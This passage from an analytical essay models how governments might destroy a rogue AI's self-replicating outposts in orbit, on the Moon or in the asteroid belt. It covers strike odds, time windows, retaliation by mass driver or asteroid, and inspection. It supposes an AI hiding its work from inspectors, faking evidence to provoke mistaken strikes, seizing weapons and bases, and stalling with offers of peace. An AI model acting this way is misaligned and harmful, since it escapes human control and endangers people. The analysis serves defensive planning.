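Suppose an attacker fires k weapons at each of N sites, and each weapon has a chance p of destroying its target. If the shots are independent, the chance of destroying every site is:

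(1 − (1 − p)^k)^N

With p = 0.7, three weapons give a 97.3% chance of destroying any one site, but small risks add up over many sites.

| Sites | Chance of destroying all with 3 weapons each | Weapons per site for a chance of at least 90% | Total weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 25% | 6 | 300 |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 8 | 8,000 |

Real shots wouldn't be independent. If all the weapons use the same software, a decoy that fools one may fool them all. In the extreme case, either every weapon works, with a 70% chance, or none does. The attacker then has a 70% chance of destroying all the sites, whether there are 10 or 50, and sending more weapons doesn't help. Using several different designs would reduce the risk that all the weapons fail together.

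Sites the attacker doesn't know about are a bigger problem. If the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing about each of 50 sites, the chance of destroying them all with six weapons per site falls from 96% to 58%. Extra weapons could not raise it above 61%.

An attacker who can see the result of each shot and fires again only at surviving sites needs an average of 1.4 weapons per site, or about 71 for 50 sites instead of 300. This could work in LEO or on the Moon, but in the main belt the attacker might have to wait 15 months for a launch window before firing again. The AI would also learn from the first shots, so later ones might be less likely to succeed.

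### When growth outruns the weapons

A strike stops being a credible way to destroy the outpost once there are more sites than the attacker can reliably hit. If the outpost starts with N₀ sites and the attacker can destroy at most M, people must start responding within this time:

T × log₂(M/N₀) − R

The table starts with one site or satellite and uses the response times from the last section, with those for the main belt rounded up to six and two years. The attacker's assumed capacity is ten sites on the Moon or in the belt, which would take about 40 weapons to destroy, and 108 satellites in LEO. The 544 American missiles considered earlier would destroy about 435 satellites if each missile had a separate target. But to have a 97% chance of destroying every satellite in a group, the attacker would have to fire five missiles at each one, which limits the group to 108.

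| Target and preparation | Response time | Window if doubling takes 5 years | Window if doubling takes 1 year | Window if doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, missiles in stock | 7 weeks | 34 years | 6.6 years | 5 months |
| Moon, borrowed craft | 8.5 months | 16 years | 2.6 years | None |
| Moon, weapons in storage | 3 months | 16 years | 3.1 years | 10 days |
| Main belt, no weapons yet | 6 years | 11 years | None | None |
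| Main belt, weapons in storage | 2 years | 15 years | 1.3 years | None |

These windows open when the outpost starts growing, so any delay in noticing it shortens the time left to strike. Building ten times as many weapons extends a window by 3.3 of the outpost's doubling times, which is 17 years for a slow outpost but just over three months for the fastest.

Satellites in low Earth orbit have no local material to build with, so the fleet can grow only through deliveries from Earth or from an outpost elsewhere. If governments control the launches, a strike there could remain a real option indefinitely. But if the AI took over a network that was still expanding, that option could disappear very quickly. At its busiest, SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation would add 108 satellites in about seven hours.

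On the Moon, a strike could stop being an option before there are ten sites. If the first site moved its computers and a reactor 500 m underground, none of the 600 kg craft considered earlier could destroy it. In the asteroid belt, sites on different asteroids need weapons on different paths, so striking ten sites would probably take at least ten launches.

### When survivors can rebuild

If one self-sufficient site out of 50 survives, the outpost needs 5.6 doublings to recover. That gives people 5.6 years to find the survivor and strike again if the outpost doubles once a year, but less than six months if it doubles once a month.

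An attacker who can keep striking doesn't have to destroy everything at once. If strikes arrive at intervals of I, the outpost shrinks as long as each one destroys more than this share of it:

1 − 2^(−I/T)

To contain an outpost that doubles every year, strikes three years apart must each destroy 87.5% of it. Strikes every 15 months, the usual interval between launch windows for the belt, must destroy 58%, and monthly strikes only 6%. If the outpost doubles every month, even monthly strikes must destroy half of it. Repeated strikes are therefore much more realistic for containing an outpost on the Moon than one in the belt. The attacker would have to keep striking for as long as any site survived.

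### Published doubling times

The slowest published design is Robert Freitas's 1980 self-copying space probe, whose 500-tonne factory would take 500 years to copy itself. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the design assumed little new technology, and most of the delay came from collecting fusion fuel.

Estimated growth is faster on the Moon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) modelled a lunar industry built over about 20 years. In one case, 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth grew to 156 tonnes. In another, 41 tonnes grew to 40,000. These figures imply average doubling times of about 5.4 and 2 years.

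The first machines in that plan couldn't copy themselves. They would build a cruder second generation, and later generations would gradually catch up with industry on Earth. People would control the robots remotely at first, and the Moon would import its chips until about the fifth generation. A blockade would therefore work for much of the 20 years. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, also expects the most complicated machinery to come from Earth at first, and notes that nobody has built a factory that copies itself.

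The Moon may also lack some materials. Metzger and colleagues say it has every element that industry needs, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar factory that needs asteroid material before it can copy itself completely. If a lunar outpost does need this material, an attacker could slow its growth by intercepting shipments from asteroids.

The best-supported estimate of fast growth is for Earth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American government data on what 402 industries buy from each other. It estimates that an economy in which AI and robots did all the work could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This assumes 2017 production methods. Growth starting from today's economy would be slower, with electricity generation taking about four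 years to double the first time.

Factories on Earth have air, water and thousands of suppliers. An outpost would have to bring or build a small version of that whole system before it could grow at this speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg imagined dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors around the Sun. They assumed full automation and allowed five years to process each batch of material. The planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Including the time to process the final batch, the collectors would grow from 1 square kilometre to 42 million billion in about 36 years, which works out at one doubling every eight months.

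Doubling in a month or less takes more speculative technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designed a solar power system for the Earth with thin panels that last only a year. It could double in ten days to a month, after allowing for factories and transport. This limit is for energy alone, and Binder warns that chips, robots and other complicated machines could take longer. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, with nanotechnology as the last stage.

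*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that living things already copy themselves this fast, and some bacteria double in under ten minutes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence about machines. It argues that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for advanced AI to develop, and cites Binder's energy study as the only known public example.

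The one-year column is therefore a reasonable guess for an outpost with very capable AI and a complete set of factories. With today's technology, an outpost wouldn't double at all without deliveries. Doubling every month would break no known physical law, but nobody has shown how to build every part of an industry that could do it.

### Would an early start be decisive?

The space-governance writer who thought a solar swarm might pass for a mine divides the contest for humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, somebody might take control of the Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, the second is a contest to control the Sun's energy with a huge swarm of solar collectors. The third is a race to other stars. The writer thinks the first stage is about 70% likely to settle the outcome and the second about 30%, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy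 could stop others from leaving the solar system.

The argument is about companies and states as well as AIs. Growth would be slow for years and then surge. In the writer's model, the collectors' area grows 80-fold in four years, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. If the first builder had spent $500 million, a rival who started four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The writer admits that the construction-time estimates are subjective.

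Slow early growth favors a strike because the outpost stays small for years. But growth surges late, with half of all the equipment appearing in the last doubling, so an outpost can look manageable until shortly before a strike is no longer feasible.

One of the two main objections commenters raised was that any technology able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth. Rivals would then expand their own industries as fast as they could, so no one would get a long lead. If weapons doubled as fast as the outpost's sites, the ratio between them would stay the same. Earth, which would start with more industry, would keep its advantage unless the AI already controlled much of that industry.

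But people might not match the AI's growth rate. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. An AI with no one to feed or house could reinvest everything and double its industry about once a year. At those rates, the AI's industry would grow 32-fold in five years and the human economy eightfold. Governments might also restrict automated factories, and new weapons would still have to wait for rockets and launch windows.

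The other objection was that the technology is far from ready and nobody could develop it in secret. This is convincing for any human company today. A superintelligence might design most of the machines before it launched anything, though it would still have to test and build them somewhere.

### Retaliation from the Moon

A government might also decide not to strike because the AI could hit back. One possible weapon is a mass driver, an electric launcher that throws cargo off the Moon without a rocket. *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (Sonntag, 2026) describes a design with a 147 m barrel and a total mass of 372 tonnes. With 20 MW of power, it could throw one tonne every two minutes.

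The same machine could throw weapons. Sonntag assumes that half of each one-tonne projectile is used up in steering and the rest hits the ground at 3.7 km/s or more. At 3.7 km/s, the remaining half-tonne carries 3,400 megajoules, equivalent to 0.8 tonnes of TNT. A day of continuous firing would deliver about 0.6 kilotons, less than a twentieth of the Hiroshima bomb's energy. Accurate hits could wreck the launch sites people needed for their next strike, though they wouldn't destroy a country. The AI could also fire at satellites.

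According to Sonntag, the launches would give little warning because a mass driver has no hot exhaust for infrared satellites to detect, and a weapon could follow the same path as ordinary cargo. An attack on the launcher would take days to arrive, and the launcher could keep firing in the meantime. Sonntag concludes that the launcher would be "inherently invulnerable" to existing weapons and more resistant to nuclear strikes than missile silos on Earth.

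Sonntag's claim goes too far. No existing weapon is designed to hit the Moon, but a mass driver can't move, and its muzzle must stay open. Solar panels supplying 20 MW would cover about 49,000 square metres, or a square 221 m on each side, and a nuclear explosion or a cloud of pellets could ruin them. Stored energy might then allow a few more shots, but not continuous firing. Sonntag is also arguing for American investment in mass drivers, and supports the case with a fictional surprise attack by China.

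Sonntag's stronger point is that a mass driver is most vulnerable during construction, when sabotage or dust kicked up by a passing spacecraft's engines could delay the work. Building this one with equipment from Earth would take 44 Starship launches, including tankers, and governments could stop those launches. An outpost that made the equipment itself would probably need much more industry first, because the design relies on superconducting coils and large refrigerators.

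Retaliation could therefore end the option of a strike while the AI still has few outposts. How much it deters people depends on what they expect to happen if they do nothing. A government that believed the AI would kill everyone anyway would probably accept the loss of its launch sites. One that thought coexistence was possible might hold off on a strike, which would give the AI a reason to offer peace while it finished the launcher.

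### Asteroids as weapons

The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in the 1990s that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. A 500 m asteroid hitting at 20 km/s would release about 7,600 megatons. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis by the charity Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan overstated the risk. (SSSB stands for small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.)

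The main argument is that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting it, because the defender only has to make it miss. A study by the research organisation RAND, quoted in the analysis, also found that it would take months "at best" to use an asteroid after deciding to do so. Anyone capable of moving one could probably build cheaper and faster weapons. Most states would also have no use for a weapon so destructive that its effects might reach their own territory.

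Suppose that asteroid would otherwise pass 1 million km from the Earth in five years. By the earlier rule for drift, a push of about 2 m/s could put it on a collision course. People who noticed a year before impact could make it miss with a push of roughly 7 cm/s, about a thirtieth as large. With a month left, they would need about 2.4 m/s, so the defender's advantage depends on early detection.

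Deflection also depends on having a way to push the asteroid. Changing its speed by 7 cm/s would take around 900 craft like NASA's DART, or probably nuclear explosions. The AI could make its own push by throwing off about 340,000 tonnes of the asteroid's rock at 1 km/s. If it still occupied the asteroid, it could push again after each deflection.

The argument about motives is weaker for a rogue AI than for a state. An AI with self-sufficient sites elsewhere might not care what happened to the Earth, unless it still depended on chips or copies of itself there. According to the analysis, settlements in space could make the threat more likely, but anyone with so much energy would probably prefer faster weapons such as lasers. An asteroid is therefore a poor way to answer an incoming strike and would be more useful as a threat made years in advance.

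### Weapons kept ready

Storing weapons in advance would lengthen the window for a strike by shortening the response time. If an outpost in the main asteroid belt doubled every year, stored weapons would create a window of about 16 months where there would otherwise be none. If an outpost doubled every month, stored weapons would add ten days to the window on the Moon and nothing in the belt.

Sonntag argues that an effective response to a hostile mass driver would need weapons already stationed in cislunar space. These weapons would have to be maintained for years, and other countries might see them as a threat to their own bases and satellites, since craft that could hit an AI's outpost could also hit a Chinese or American one.

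A standing force also makes a mistaken strike more likely. If the chance of one were 1% a year, it would reach 26% over 30 years. A rogue AI might try to cause a mistaken strike with false evidence, or take over the weapons itself. Physical locks that people must open on site would help protect weapons stored on the ground, but not those in space. Keeping most of the force on Earth would be safer and would add only a few days to a strike on the Moon, provided the rockets were ready too.

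### Inspection

Inspection could help by revealing an outpost earlier. If the number of sites doubles every year, finding them two years sooner leaves a quarter as many to strike. Sonntag thinks checks at the lunar site would give more confidence than checks before launch, with satellites around the Moon keeping watch between inspections.

Inspectors could look for the machines that make an outpost self-sufficient. An agreement to keep chip factories off the Moon and asteroids, for example, would leave every outpost dependent on supplies that governments could cut off. Enforcing it would be difficult in the asteroid belt, where a visit takes months. An inspection craft able to approach a base could also attack it, so owners would want to limit how close it came, and the AI could use those limits to hide its work.

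### Human bases beyond Earth

If people had factories and weapons on the Moon, they wouldn't depend entirely on launches from Earth. A missile from one lunar base could reach a site on the other side of the Moon in about an hour. That would save days of flight, but it wouldn't shorten the weeks that governments might spend identifying the outpost and deciding to attack.

Garretson argues that industry off the Earth would deny an enemy a quick victory, because the enemy would have to destroy factories and launch sites both on Earth and in space. An attack on the space factories would also warn people that another might follow on Earth. He acknowledges that the technology still has to mature. NASA spends $8.3 billion a year on Artemis, its programme to return people to the Moon, and less than 2% of that amount on using materials found in space.

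A rogue AI could also seize these bases, gaining robots, power supplies and factories that it would otherwise need years to build. An AI that took over eight working sites would skip the first three doublings, which at one doubling a year would leave people three fewer years to respond. Keeping human crews at the bases, with manual switches for power and launchers, would make a takeover harder, but each crew would need food, air and a way home.
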